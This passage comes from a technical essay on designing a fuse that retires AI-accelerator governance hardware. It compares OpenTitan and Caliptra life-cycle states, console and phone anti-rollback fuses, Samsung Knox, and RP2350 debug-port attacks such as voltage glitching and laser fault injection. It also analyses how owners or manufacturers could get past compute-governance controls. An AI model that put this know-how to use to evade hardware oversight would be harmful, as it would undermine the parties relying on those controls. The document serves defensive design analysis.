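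The circuit is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which generates a key from tiny accidental differences between transistors rather than storing one. Each chip therefore has its own key. To destroy the key, the chip raises the voltage on the lines that feed these transistors. The extra current breaks the longest wires by electromigration, as in many eFuses. The transistors, which normally run at less than 1 volt, also receive 2.5 volts. This breaks down their gate insulation, much as in an antifuse. The process destroys the differences that produced the key, so nobody could restore the key without a copy made earlier.

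Destroying a key would be a good way to end some of a guarantee processor's powers. Without its signing key, for instance, the processor could no longer produce certificates about what the accelerator had done. But destroying a key wouldn't be enough to retire the processor, because it doesn't need a secret to block a training job. And if the accelerator runs only when it receives a message signed with the destroyed key, it would stop working too. That would suit another use Hunt-Schroeder suggests, making parts useless at the end of their lives so that they can't return to the market as counterfeits.

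### What a blown fuse should mean

Designers have to choose whether a blown fuse permits or forbids a function. This choice is called the fuse's polarity. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues common design weaknesses, lists the wrong choice as CWE-1253.

In MITRE's example, a chip reads a fuse called "do_secure_boot". Confusingly, the chip performs secure boot if the value is 0 and skips it if the value is 1. A new fuse reads 0, so the chip is secure when it leaves the factory. But an attacker with inexpensive equipment can blow the fuse, restart the chip and load any firmware. MITRE recommends that a blown fuse never put a product into an insecure state. If the values were reversed, the attacker would have to turn a 1 back into a 0, which MITRE thinks might be possible, but only with specialised and expensive equipment.

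A retirement fuse has the polarity that MITRE warns against. Blowing the fuse turns the rules off, so anyone who can blow it can put the accelerator into a state that is insecure from the viewpoint of a government that relies on the rules. Reversing the polarity would remove this weakness, but the fuse could then no longer serve as an off-switch. The accelerator would be ungoverned when new, the factory would blow the fuse to start the governance, and ending it would require restoring the blown fuse, which is impossible.

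Adding another fuse doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the factory burns a fuse G to start governance, and someone can later burn a fuse R to end it, so that

rules on = G AND (NOT R)

G now has the safe polarity, but R is still a fuse that anyone able to burn it can use to escape.

The same polarity suits the owner. After retirement, someone else could regain control of the chip only by undoing a burn. The physics therefore protects the owner after retirement but doesn't protect the treaty partners before it. They have to rely on whatever controls the burning current, such as a secret token, a signature from several governments or a physical lock.

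### OpenTitan's one-way life cycle

OpenTitan has a burn with the same awkward polarity, and its designers surrounded it with conditions. The chip moves through a series of states held in OTP memory, and it can never go back to an earlier one. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* lists the states and the permitted moves between them. It begins in a raw state where almost nothing works, alternates between locked and unlocked test states in the factory, and then enters a state for development or normal use. The later states are the relevant ones here:

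| State | How a chip enters it | What works | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROD (normal use) | With a token, after factory testing | Processor on; debug and factory test access off | RMA or SCRAP |
| PROD_END (normal use, final) | With a token, after factory testing | Same as PROD | SCRAP |
| RMA (returned for fault-finding) | From PROD, with a token unique to the chip | Processor, debug and factory test access all on | SCRAP |
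| SCRAP (dead) | On command, without a token or the owner's consent | Only a port for reading the state | None |
| INVALID (unrecognised) | Through corruption, failure or attack | Same as SCRAP | None |

RMA stands for "return material authorisation", the process by which a customer sends back a faulty part. The RMA burn opens the chip to examination, which would be dangerous if the wrong person could trigger it, so it requires a token that the manufacturer holds for each chip. To stop the manufacturer from abusing the token, the hardware erases everything the owner has stored in flash memory before it allows the burn, and the change of state alters the chip's keys. The manufacturer can then examine the chip but can't use it to impersonate the owner.

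PROD_END is closer to retirement in its purpose. A chip in this state works as it would in PROD, but the manufacturer has permanently given up the ability to open it through RMA. A chip already in PROD can't move to PROD_END, so someone has to choose between them when factory testing ends. A retirement state would have to be entered by burning fuses in the field, as RMA is, and would have to remove a power over a chip that keeps working, as PROD_END does.

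The tokens are 128 bits long. OpenTitan stores only a hash of each one, a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse, so an attacker who reads the fuse memory still doesn't have the token. When someone submits a token, the chip hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash three times. The chip allows only 24 attempts to change state over its life, including successful ones. It adds one to a counter in OTP memory before it checks the token, so cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't restore the attempt. After each attempt, the chip stays inert until it restarts.

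The chance of guessing a 128-bit token in 24 attempts is about 7 in 10³⁸. But once the attempts run out, the chip stays in its current state forever. If a retirement fuse had the same limit, anyone who could submit wrong tokens could prevent an accelerator from ever being released.

### Unrecognised values and leftover signals

OpenTitan stores its state in 320 bits, divided into 20 words of 16 bits, and each word has six more bits for error correction. Each word can move through a fixed series of values, and each step keeps the bits already burned and burns four more. Any two states differ in at least two words, and therefore by at least eight burned bits. The manufacturer chooses most of the patterns at random when designing the chip and keeps them secret.

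The chip treats any pattern it doesn't recognise as INVALID and shuts down. Someone who burned bits at random, or forced the memory to output all ones, would disable the chip rather than unlock it. For a retirement fuse, this would protect well against crude attempts to switch off the governance function early. An attacker who knew the right pattern and could burn specific bits would still succeed, and would probably need to extract the pattern from only one chip of that design.

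This protection would increase the risk of bricking the accelerator. If the power failed halfway through the retirement burn, the chip might restart with a pattern that was neither "governed" nor "retired" and refuse to run. A designer could instead make the chip treat unrecognised patterns as "governed" and allow another attempt. A badly burned or ageing fuse could then bring the rules back, but it wouldn't brick an expensive accelerator.

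Even in SCRAP, one port, the life-cycle controller's own test port, remains reachable so that someone can confirm that the chip is disabled. An owner could use an equivalent port on a retired accelerator to check that the burn had worked. Because that connection would still work after retirement, the design would have to ensure that it could only report the chip's status.

SCRAP once had a bug that made its emergency signal, which causes other blocks to wipe their secrets, turn on, then off, then on again. The fuse controller also received this signal and responded by resetting its outputs to their defaults. The life-cycle controller was still reading those outputs, so it read an invalid pattern in place of SCRAP, and the test port reported INVALID. Schaffner, in *[lc_ctrl] Add scrap state for main FSM*, fixed this by making the life-cycle controller stop reading the fuses once it has detected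 SCRAP. The fix probably dates from around mid-2021, since Schaffner (2021), in *[otp_ctrl] Refine escalation behavior in life cycle partition*, changed a related part of the design that June.

The fault came from a loop in which the signal switched off the circuit that produced it, though the fuses were correct throughout. Retirement could easily create the same kind of loop, because the natural place for the fuse-reading circuit is inside the governance hardware that the fuse shuts down. That circuit would have to keep working after retirement, and the owner would want it to be as simple as possible.

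Another hazard is that copies of old settings can remain after a function is switched off. Some OpenTitan blocks keep their own copy of the debug permission so that a debugging session can survive a reset. Turning the permission off doesn't clear those copies, so OpenTitan has a separate signal to clear them. A designer adding a retirement fuse would need to find every register on the accelerator that still holds an old instruction from the enclosure, such as one to limit speed or block a network link.

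### The same states in Caliptra

Hardware meant for data centres already uses OpenTitan's life cycle. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes a version of Caliptra that reuses the OpenTitan controller and nearly all its states. The development state has become a manufacturing state called MANUF, while PROD, PROD_END, RMA, SCRAP and INVALID keep their names. Caliptra sits inside a larger chip and records what firmware that chip has loaded. CHIPS Alliance intends it to sign reports about this for outsiders.

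Caliptra makes the most drastic burns harder to trigger. A request to enter RMA or SCRAP works only while someone holds a particular pin on the chip at the right voltage to show that they are physically present, so an attacker with only a network connection couldn't scrap a data centre's chips. A retirement fuse could use a similar pin, but it would do little to stop an owner with physical access from retiring the accelerator early.

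CHIPS Alliance also warns that a reset during programming can corrupt OTP values, and that programming the same word twice may damage the memory. It considers the risk of corruption minor for software because manufacturers burn most of the fuses in a controlled environment. The life-cycle bits are an exception because they can change in the field, and a retirement bit would be another.

The biggest difference is in PROD_END. OpenTitan offers no way to unlock debugging temporarily on a chip in normal use. Its designers rejected the idea as too dangerous, because an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. Caliptra allows temporary unlocking in both PROD and PROD_END. To request it, someone sets a pin before the chip starts. Caliptra then wipes its device secrets from its registers and issues a random challenge. If the reply carries valid signatures from an authorised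 key, Caliptra can open debug access at one of several levels, eight by default. The larger chip's designers decide what most of those levels permit. Unlocking doesn't change the life-cycle fuses, and the chip stays in PROD_END.

In OpenTitan, PROD_END closes the manufacturer's last way into a working chip, but in Caliptra the state of the same name closes RMA and still allows access with a valid signature. An owner who reads "PROD_END" from the fuses therefore needs to know which keys the chip still accepts before concluding that nobody else can get in.

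## What do fuses in game consoles and phones show?

Intel could burn its AVX-512 fuses only in the factory. Makers of game consoles and phones burn fuses by software update, in devices that customers already own. Many of those customers wanted to undo the effect, and some had the skill and time to try. A retirement fuse would face similar conditions, so these devices are a useful test of the idea. Most of them use fuses as a version counter.

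### How an anti-rollback counter works

An anti-rollback fuse counter stores the lowest firmware version that the chip will accept. Each time that minimum rises, the chip burns at least one more fuse, and it reads the count from the number of burned fuses. It can't count in ordinary binary because a burned fuse can't be reset, and binary counting has to turn some 1s back into 0s. Going from 3 to 4, for example, changes 011 to 100. Thirty-two fuses can therefore record at most 32 increases, whereas an ordinary 32-bit counter can go past four billion.

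Suppose a chip has four burned fuses and its owner installs firmware version 5. The start-up code checks the signature, then compares the firmware's version number, v, with the number of burned fuses, b:

- If v is less than b, the chip refuses to run the firmware.
- If v equals b, the chip runs it.
- If v is greater than b, the chip burns v − b more fuses and then runs it.

Here v is 5 and b is 4, so the chip burns one fuse and starts. Later the owner tries to go back to version 3. Its signature is still valid, but 3 is less than 5, so the chip stops. Version 4 would fail too, even though it worked before the update. The owner can reinstall version 5 as often as they like.

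The chip has to check a file's signature before it burns any fuses. Otherwise anyone could label a forged file as version 32, and the chip would burn all its fuses before rejecting the file. After that it would reject every genuine release as well.

### The Xbox 360's two counters

Microsoft's Xbox 360 has 768 fuse bits in its main processor, according to Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a page by hobbyists who run their own software on the console. The bits form 12 sets of 64:

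| Sets | What they hold | When the console or factory burns them |
|---|---|---|
| 00–01 | Whether the console is a retail or development model; these sets also turn off the processor's debug port | In the factory |
| 02 | Version counter for the second boot stage | When Microsoft updates that stage, which is rare |
| 03–06 | Two copies of a key unique to the console | Apparently when the console first starts |
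| 07–11 | Version counter for the system software | At each system update |

Sets 07 to 11 contain 320 fuses. The console burns four each time it advances the update counter, so there is room for about 80 updates. Microsoft originally planned to advance the counter only for updates that fixed a critical flaw, such as one in two early versions of the hypervisor, the small program that controls what all other software may do. It then decided to burn fuses at every update.

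The two counters did not protect the console equally well. Each has a matching number in the console's flash memory, stored with the software it protects, and the console compares that number with the fuses when it starts. For set 02, the number is inside a boot stage that Microsoft signed, so editing it breaks the signature and the console won't start. This counter worked against owners who had been using an older flaw to run their own software. Once they installed an update to this boot stage, they could not go back to the earlier version, even if they knew their console's unique key.

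For sets 07 to 11, the number is in a later stage that Microsoft encrypted with the console's key but did not sign. Encryption alone doesn't prove who wrote a file, so someone who had the key could decrypt this stage, change the number to match the fuses, and start an older version of the system. The fuses had recorded every update correctly, but the console compared them with a number that its owner could edit. To get the key, the owner generally had to be running unauthorised software already, so this weakness mainly helped people who had broken in another way.

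Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack* describes a fault injection attack on a boot stage that never checked the revocation fuses, so Microsoft could not block the attack by burning more fuses.

Nobody is publicly known to have reset a burned counter on an Xbox 360, although some owners kept more fuses from burning by removing a resistor that supplied the voltage. Attackers got past the counter by finding a start-up stage that didn't check it or a number they could edit. On an accelerator, a retirement fuse would control only the stages that check it. If a chip has five start-up stages and only the fourth reads the fuse, the first three behave the same whether or not the fuse is burned.

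### The Nintendo Switch and its unfixable start-up code

The original Nintendo Switch uses a Tegra X1 processor from Nvidia. JonLuca's *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* (2018) describes a check like the one in the example above. Each version of the system software specifies how many fuses should be burned. The console doesn't start if more than that number are burned, but if fewer are, it burns enough to reach the number and continues starting.

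Sources differ on how many fuses the Switch has for preventing downgrades. The Tegra chip has eight 32-bit words reserved for the device maker's use. JonLuca counts only the word that he says the boot loader checks, which gives 32. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a page on a technical wiki about the console, labels two of the eight words as anti-downgrade fuses, which gives 64. The chip also has a redundant copy of each bit, and software has to write both copies, so the 64 bits take up 128 physical fuses.

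As with the Xbox 360, there is no public case of anyone resetting a burned counter. JonLuca thinks physically altering the chip is possible in theory but far too invasive and expensive to be practical.

In April 2018, however, hackers released an exploit for the Switch's boot ROM, the read-only program that runs first. The exploit used a memory-copying error in a USB recovery mode to run code before the boot loader counted the fuses, so that code could skip the count. According to JonLuca, the error affected all roughly 15 million consoles then in use. Nintendo couldn't fix them with an update because an update can't rewrite read-only memory.

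Nintendo used fuses to fix the consoles it made later. The Tegra's boot ROM can read a block of patch fuses when it starts and substitute their contents for chosen instructions as the processor fetches them. Switchbrew found that these fuses contain a correction for the 2018 flaw in one batch of later consoles.

An accelerator designer might want patch fuses too, because a mistake in the code that reads the retirement bit would otherwise be permanent. But anyone who could burn the unused patch fuses after retirement could change the code that runs before every other check, and might restore the governance rules by doing so. Switchbrew also lists a Tegra fuse named "disable_fuse_program", which presumably prevents any more burning. A retirement sequence could end by burning a fuse like this, but only after the chip confirmed that all the other burns had worked, because nobody could repeat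 them afterwards.

The Tegra also has a mode that bypasses its fuses. Setting one register turns it on, but only on hardware whose "production_mode" fuse is unburned. If an accelerator had a similar mode, its owner would need to know that the factory had burned the fuse that disables it. Otherwise, the mode might bypass the chip's retirement bit.

### OnePlus: a temporary block and a permanent fuse

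Phone owners sometimes go back to older software because an update drains the battery or removes a feature. Others replace the manufacturer's system with an independent one, known as a custom ROM. In January 2026, some owners of phones made by the Chinese company OnePlus found that going back to older software could leave them with a dead phone. Reports from the time mix up several different claims.

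The first detailed account came from users. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) relayed it on 19 January from the website DroidWin, which credited a member of the developer forum XDA. Installing certain new builds of ColorOS, the system that OnePlus uses in China, reportedly burned an anti-rollback fuse. Installing older software after that would make the phone unusable, and the usual repair tools would not revive it. The phones listed included the OnePlus 13, 13T and 15 and the Ace 5 series. The only reported remedy was a new motherboard, which also replaces the processor. The fuses are inside the processor, according to another Android Authority article.

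OnePlus responded about a week later, in a statement published in Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). It said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades from certain builds to strengthen security, and that its next routine update would allow them again. Customers could contact its after-sales service to downgrade sooner. OnePlus confirmed that the statement covered OxygenOS, its system for phones outside China. The statement did not mention a fuse, and it listed the affected builds as 16.0.2.50x, whereas users and the press had named builds beginning with 16.0.3.

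The best evidence for a fuse counter is therefore the firmware itself. Docs.rs' *arbscan 0.1.1* describes a program that extracts the anti-rollback number from boot loader files for Qualcomm processors, which these phones use. DroidWin's *How to Check Anti RollBack Index of OnePlus Device & Firmware* lists the numbers for several phones as of 2 February. The latest builds for the OnePlus 12 and 13 were at level 1 in every region listed. Those for the OnePlus 15 were at level 0, including build 16.0.3.503, which would burn a fuse according to earlier reports. The numbers in the files are more reliable than forum posts, so the early warnings about the OnePlus 15 were probably wrong. The numbers show which updates would require a burn, but they don't directly show what any particular phone has burned.

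Several reports also confused the burn with the failure that can follow it. 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* wrote that software older than the new builds "trips a 'fuse'" and bricks the phone. DroidWin's guide likewise begins by warning that a downgrade blows the fuse, although it gives the correct rule further down. danielspringer.at's *Firmware portal*, an archive of phone software, sets the rule out in three cases:

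| Level already enforced by the phone | Level of the new firmware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The phone works, and its level rises to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | The phone works |
| 1 | 0 | The phone is bricked |

The update burns the fuse, and the phone keeps working. A later downgrade burns no fuse, but it stops the phone from starting because it replaces the boot firmware with a version the processor won't run.

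An accelerator could fail in the same way. Its retirement fuse might burn correctly and the chip might run for a year, until a technician restored a firmware backup from before retirement and the chip refused to start. The designers would be at fault for leaving no way to recover from the wrong firmware, though people might blame the burn. A chip that can still accept correct firmware through a simple recovery route is much less likely to be scrapped. The designers would also have to make sure that nobody could use this route to bring the old rules back.

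### Did OnePlus downgrades return?

Downgrades appear to have returned, though the evidence is thin. DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!*, which the site kept updating, says that OnePlus removed its official downgrade packages for the OnePlus 12 and 13. According to the report, OnePlus later began releasing packages for downgrading from OxygenOS 16, a few at a time, through the ColorOS Downgrade Assistant. OnePlus does not seem to have confirmed this publicly.

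These packages could work on a phone with a burned fuse only if their boot firmware was at level 1. To achieve that, OnePlus could have combined an older system with newer boot firmware, or renumbered and re-signed the older boot firmware. DroidWin's list of builds to avoid hints that it did one of these. For the OnePlus 12, OnePlus 13 and Ace 5, the list includes build 15.0.0.862, from the previous generation of the system, alongside the new builds that burn the fuse. If that build is at level 1, OnePlus had released an older system that a phone with a burned fuse would accept. DroidWin doesn't report this build's level, so this is unproven.

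The anti-rollback level itself remained. OnePlus had promised only that downgrades would return, though Sattelberg, in *OnePlus says its anti-rollback measures are only temporary, downgrades returning soon*, took the company's statement to mean that the whole mechanism was temporary. In the forum thread *Oneplus 13 OP13 Anti Rollback Level (ARB=1)?*, the owner of a European OnePlus 13 who had installed successive official updates reported that build 16.0.0.210 was the last at level 0. The next, 16.0.5.703, had security patches from April 2026 and was at level 1. A participant in another thread, *Oneplus 13 mit ARB = 1*, reported that build 16.0.7.201 was also at level 1. The block on downgrades could therefore be temporary even if the fuse is permanent.

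The owner of the European phone then replaced OnePlus's software with /e/OS, an independent version of Android. This worked because the /e/OS package also contained boot firmware at level 1. The fuse limits which boot firmware the phone can use but does not tie it to the rest of OnePlus's software. The /e/OS developers presumably depend on OnePlus for firmware that the processor will accept.

Google handled a similar change more openly. According to 9to5Google, it announced that the Android 13 update for the Pixel 6 series would raise the boot loader's "anti-roll back version" and that owners could not reverse the upgrade, because the older software had a security vulnerability. Google has done this twice with the Pixel 6 series, according to DroidWin. Owners who read the notice could decide whether to install the update. Owners of accelerators would need at least as much warning before any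 fuse burn that might affect which firmware they could use.

### Whoever signs the firmware chooses its number

An anti-rollback counter restricts the owner, a thief, a repair shop and anyone else who has the device. It doesn't restrict the holder of the signing key in the same way. The chip runs firmware if

the signature is valid AND v ≥ b

and the person who signs the firmware also decides what v is. In the example above, version 5 left the chip with five burned fuses. The manufacturer could take the contents of version 3, label them version 6 and sign the result. The chip would burn a sixth fuse and run the old software. The owner couldn't do this, because changing the label would break the signature. The Xbox 360 shows why the signature matters: owners could edit the number in the unsigned stage but not the one in the signed stage.

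This exception lets the manufacturer undo a faulty update by reissuing the previous version under a higher number. OnePlus may have helped its customers in roughly this way. On a governed accelerator, the manufacturer could bring the rules back the same way.

Suppose a treaty ends and the manufacturer signs firmware version 9, which releases the chip by containing no rules. Installing it burns the ninth fuse, so the chip refuses the older versions that enforced the treaty. This protects the owner, because neither a government that kept a copy of version 8 nor an intruder can reinstall it. But the manufacturer can put the old rules into version 10. If the owner installs version 10, perhaps because it also fixes a serious bug, the chip burns a tenth fuse and can never go back to the rule-free version 9.

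Burning all the remaining fuses wouldn't help. A chip with all 32 fuses burned must still accept firmware labelled version 32, or it couldn't restart. The manufacturer can sign as many different programs with that label as it likes.

An owner who never installs version 10 is safe from it, as long as nobody else can install it on the machine and version 9 keeps working without updates. This could be a reasonable defence for an accelerator in an isolated data centre, but it depends on the owner's control of the building and the network, and the owner gives up the manufacturer's future security fixes. Refusing the update also works without any fuse, so the counter adds protection only against the older versions.

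To restrict the manufacturer as well, a fuse would have to do something other than count versions. It could disconnect the governance circuits so that no firmware could use them. Or it could make the chip reject the manufacturer's key, but then someone else would have to supply working firmware.

### Samsung's Knox bit

Samsung phones have a fuse, often called the Knox warranty bit, that records whether the phone has ever started with software Samsung didn't approve. Knox is Samsung's security system, which lets an employer, for example, keep work data in an encrypted container on an employee's phone. The fuse burns if the phone loads an unofficial boot loader or kernel (the core of the operating system), or if the owner modifies the system to gain full control of it. In a 2013 post on the company's Knox blog, Samsung's Peng Ning wrote that the burn's only purpose is to record such an event.

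Burning the fuse permanently disables some of the phone's features. Ning explained that the phone can no longer create a Knox container or open the data in an existing one. Samsung Pay and Secure Folder, an app for private files, also stop working. The phone can still make calls, run most apps and go online. Samsung may also refuse warranty repairs in the United States, although American consumer law may forbid this if the modification did not cause the fault.

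The Knox fuse is the closest parallel to retirement in any widely used device. It can burn years after the phone leaves the factory, and it permanently disables a particular set of secure functions while the phone keeps working. An accelerator's retirement fuse would need to do much the same, but would disable the guarantee processor's functions instead of the Knox container.

Some of the losses are harder to reverse than others. Unofficial workarounds can restore some of the blocked apps, which suggests that those apps check the bit in software and that the workarounds give them a false value. According to some websites, custom firmware could also clear the bit on phones with older versions of Knox. Software can't rebuild a burned fuse, so if the method worked at all, it probably changed the value that the phone reported.

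Burning the Knox bit takes services away from the phone's owner but nothing from Samsung, which keeps its signing key and still decides which software counts as official. The burn also doesn't free the owner to run other software. The owner gets that freedom by unlocking the boot loader, where Samsung allows it, and the fuse only records that the owner has run such software. Knox therefore provides no evidence that burning a fuse can remove an outside party's control, which an off-switch for governance hardware would have to do.

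Samsung also had an easier problem, because a burned Knox bit means less trust, the safe polarity that MITRE recommends. A thief who burns it on a stolen phone loses access to the work data, so Samsung can let the phone burn the fuse without a token or anyone's approval. A retirement fuse has the opposite polarity, so Knox is little help in deciding how to authorise retirement.

The Knox bit in Samsung phones suggests how other parties might treat a retired chip. An employer can refuse to put work data on a phone whose Knox bit has been burned. Treaty partners could likewise refuse to trust guarantees from a retired accelerator, which an inspector could identify by reading the fuse. But a single burned bit looks the same whether a quorum authorised the retirement or the owner forced it early. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need another record, such as a certificate that the guarantee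 processor signed just before it shut down.

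## Has debug access stayed off after it was fused off?

Unlike Samsung's Knox bit, a debug fuse removes a means of controlling the chip, which is closer to what retirement requires. Through a debug port, which often follows a standard called JTAG, an engineer can stop a processor, read its memory and change what it does next. Factories need this access to test chips, but a thief could use it to copy firmware or read secret keys, so many manufacturers burn a fuse that closes the port before they ship the product. Researchers have reopened several ports that were meant to stay closed. In the best-documented cases, they attacked something between the fuse and the port without altering the burned fuse.

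### Locks with a key and locks without one

In a white paper on its RP2350 microcontroller, Raspberry Pi calls debugger access an obvious security risk and advises customers to disable every form of it on the products they release.

Manufacturers still have good reasons to keep some access to the chip, since they may need to look inside a returned product to find out what went wrong and whether the rest of the batch has the same fault. Digi, which builds small computer modules around NXP's i.MX6 processors, recommends a fuse setting that blocks debugging but leaves boundary scan working, and advises against the one that blocks JTAG completely. Its factory uses JTAG for boundary scan, which tests the connections between a chip and its circuit board, and it warns that losing this could affect how it handles returned parts. Digi also documents a setting in which the JTAG port opens only to someone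 who answers a challenge using a 56-bit secret key.

Engineers call this last arrangement authenticated debug. OpenTitan's RMA state, which a chip enters only with its own token, and Caliptra's signed debug requests serve the same purpose.

*Hash-Based Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, from the Chinese chipmaker Espressif, describes a "hard" fuse that permanently disables the JTAG debug port on the company's ESP32-S3 microcontroller and a "soft" setting that a key can reverse. To use the soft setting, the product's maker writes a 256-bit secret into the chip's fuses, blocks software from reading it, and burns the soft-disable bits. To reopen the port later, firmware on the chip has to submit a value calculated from the secret. The hardware does the same calculation and opens the port if the results match. A reset closes it again. If the maker has also burned the hard fuse, even the correct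 value won't reopen the port.

According to Espressif, burning the soft bits will "permanently disable JTAG unless the correct key value is provided". Anyone with the key can therefore turn debug access back on. On an accelerator, a lock like this would leave a way to control the chip after its governance hardware was retired, because someone with a working debugger might be able to switch the old rules back on.

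The soft setting can also be reversed in another way, even though its individual fuses cannot. It has three bits, and the port is closed when an odd number of them are burned, so burning a second bit reopens the port and burning the third closes it again. Espressif's example code burns all three at once, which leaves no spare bit for reopening the port. Designers of a retirement fuse would have to ensure that no later burn could change the effect of earlier ones.

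An owner would also need a reliable way to check the lock. On the ESP32-S3, the firmware function that submits the unlocking value returns success even if the value is wrong and the port stays closed. Connecting a debugger to the port is a better test than relying on the firmware's report.

### The RP2350 hacking challenge

Raspberry Pi is unusual in having paid strangers to attack its fuses. In August 2024 it released the RP2350, which has secure boot, antifuse OTP memory, detectors for abrupt voltage changes, and a coprocessor that checks the start-up code for signs of interference. It also published the start-up code and announced a contest to recover a 128-bit secret from the OTP memory of a locked chip. Secure boot accepted only signed firmware, fuses had disabled debugging, and the signed firmware blocked access to the part of the memory that held the secret. Raspberry Pi's *Security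 through transparency* reports the results.

The contest was meant to last a month, with a prize of $10,000. Nobody had won by the deadline, so Raspberry Pi raised the prize to $20,000 and extended the contest to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each. It had also hired Hextree, a security training and research company, to test the chip separately. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later described all five attacks, including Hextree's, in a peer-reviewed paper also called *Security through Transparency*.

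| Researchers | What they attacked | Result | Fixed in the 2025 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | The reading of the fuses at start-up, by disturbing the power | Debugging on, and disabled processor cores running | Yes |
| Marius Muench | A restart command in the start-up code, by disturbing the voltage | The chip ran unsigned firmware | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | The signature check, with a laser | The chip ran unsigned firmware | Yes |
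| IOActive | The antifuse memory, with an ion beam | Combined values of neighbouring bits | No |
| Hextree (hired) | The locking of the OTP memory, with electromagnetic pulses | Access to memory that should have been locked | Yes |

Cullen's entry matters most for a retirement fuse. The RP2350 has both Arm and RISC-V processor cores. Secure boot works only on the Arm cores, so a locked chip's fuses disable the RISC-V cores.

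A fixed circuit reads these settings when the chip starts, before any software runs. The designers expected that someone might disturb the power during this step, so the circuit also reads a test word with a preset value. If the wrong value comes back, the chip can detect that the read failed. Cullen found a disturbance that left the test word correct but made the memory return that word again in place of the real settings.

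The test word corresponded to settings that allowed debugging and disabled both kinds of core. Given these contradictory settings, the chip started the RISC-V cores. Its debug port was now open and it was running processors that the fuses had disabled, which made the secret easy to read. Cullen had not changed any fuses, so a laboratory that imaged the memory afterwards would have found the original settings, and an undisturbed restart would have restored the restrictions.

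Two design choices made this worse. The RP2350's test word was also a valid setting, whereas OpenTitan treats any undefined life-cycle pattern as invalid and shuts the chip down. The RP2350 also kept using the values it had read at start-up without checking them against the fuses again. OpenTitan does make later checks, which would probably have caught the mismatch once the power recovered, though perhaps not before an attacker had read something valuable.

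Keysight's *Security Highlight* estimates that someone could repeat Cullen's attack with well under $1,000 of equipment. Courdesses built his own laser system, and Keysight puts the cost of that approach below €1,000. Both attacks need irreversible changes to the chip first, according to Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) in *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix*.

A similar fault on an AI chip would mostly threaten the parties relying on the rules, because the owner of a governed accelerator has physical access to it and would benefit if it read an unburned retirement fuse as burned. The fault lasts only until the next restart, but Keysight suggests that a small add-on circuit could repeat the two voltage attacks automatically. Hobbyists fit such circuits to game consoles for under $100, which is far less than the price of an accelerator, so the enclosure's voltage sensors would have to be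 good at detecting these attacks.

Hextree's researchers found that two well-timed pulses could stop the start-up code from locking a page of OTP memory, so that a user could both read the page and write to it. Write access can be used to burn intact fuses, though not to restore burned ones. If the retirement bits were on such a page, an attacker might be able to actually burn them instead of faking a burn.

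The results led Raspberry Pi to lower its estimates of how well its voltage detectors worked, how hard it was to inject several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack would cost. At the highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many voltage disturbances but missed enough that an attack was still feasible. They monitor particular places on the chip, and an electromagnetic pulse can affect a small area elsewhere.

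### What the 2025 revision fixed

Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, called A4, in July 2025. Its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the engineers changed some wiring layers but not the transistors. New read-only start-up code removed the flaws that Muench, Courdesses and Hextree had found. To stop Cullen's attack, the engineers changed the circuitry around the OTP memory, because the antifuses themselves were not faulty. The revision did not address IOActive's imaging, and Raspberry Pi planned to publish advice on storing secrets differently to counter it.

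Raspberry Pi stopped making the original version and withdrew the remaining stock. By then it had sold over half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, as well as chips for other companies' products, and a change to the wiring can't fix chips already sold. Customers could block two of the attacks on the older chip by burning more fuses to switch off the features that the attackers had used. Blocking Hextree's attack this way also disabled firmware updates over USB. Raspberry Pi had no such remedy for Cullen's attack.

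A microcontroller that costs about a dollar is easy to replace, but if researchers found a fault like this in an accelerator's retirement circuit, the owner might have thousands of affected chips in a data centre, each worth tens of thousands of dollars. The manufacturer would want to find such a fault before production, and an open contest to find faults in a cheap test chip with the same circuit might be a good way to do that.

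### The 2026 attack on the revised chip

A year after the revision, another researcher reopened the debug port on an A4 chip. He was Antoine Plin, an intern at Ledger, which makes secure devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The attack in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) targeted a register that can override the fuses. It didn't interfere with how the chip reads the fuses, which Raspberry Pi had strengthened by then.

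The RP2350 stores its debug fuse setting in eight places and disables debugging if at least three are burned, so the port stays closed even if five copies fail. But trusted firmware can turn debugging back on while the chip is running by writing to a single register. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026), from Ledger's security team, Donjon, quotes the chip's datasheet as stating that the fuse setting "can be fully overridden" in this way. The register has no backup copies, and Plin gained full debug access to one of the two cores by changing two of its bits with a laser.

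Finding those bits took much longer than changing them. Plin located the register by the faint infrared light its transistors emit when they switch, which took about 55 hours of imaging. Plin then searched only about 0.006% of the chip's logic with the laser and found two sensitive spots, 1.7 micrometres apart. After that, reopening the port took as little as five seconds, and it stayed open without further pulses until the chip fully reset. The pulses also set the bits that lock the register, so the chip's own firmware could no longer close the port.

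After a normal start, debug access alone did not reveal the secret, because the firmware had already locked the page of memory that held it. Plin recovered the secret by combining the attack with a recovery mode in which the chip stops before running that firmware. Plin concludes that firmware can't fully prevent the attack, because no firmware defence runs in that mode.

The attack requires destructive preparation to expose the back of the chip and about $250,000 of equipment, and Plin demonstrated it on only one device. Plin reported the findings to Raspberry Pi on 28 July 2026. The company does not appear to have announced a fix, and it had no plans for another revision when it released A4.

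Plin recommends extending the redundancy from the fuses to the register that grants access. For a retirement fuse, leaving out the override would be better still, because whoever signs the trusted firmware could use it to reopen the port without a laser attack. That may be useful on the RP2350, since a company that makes a product can sign firmware to debug its own devices, but on a retired accelerator it could return control to the manufacturer without any change to the fuses.

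If the voting rule requires only three burned copies out of eight, ageing or a few bad readings are very unlikely to cancel a retirement, but someone trying to retire the chip early would have to burn or fake only three copies. A higher threshold would protect the treaty partners better but the owner less well.

### Access that customers didn't know about

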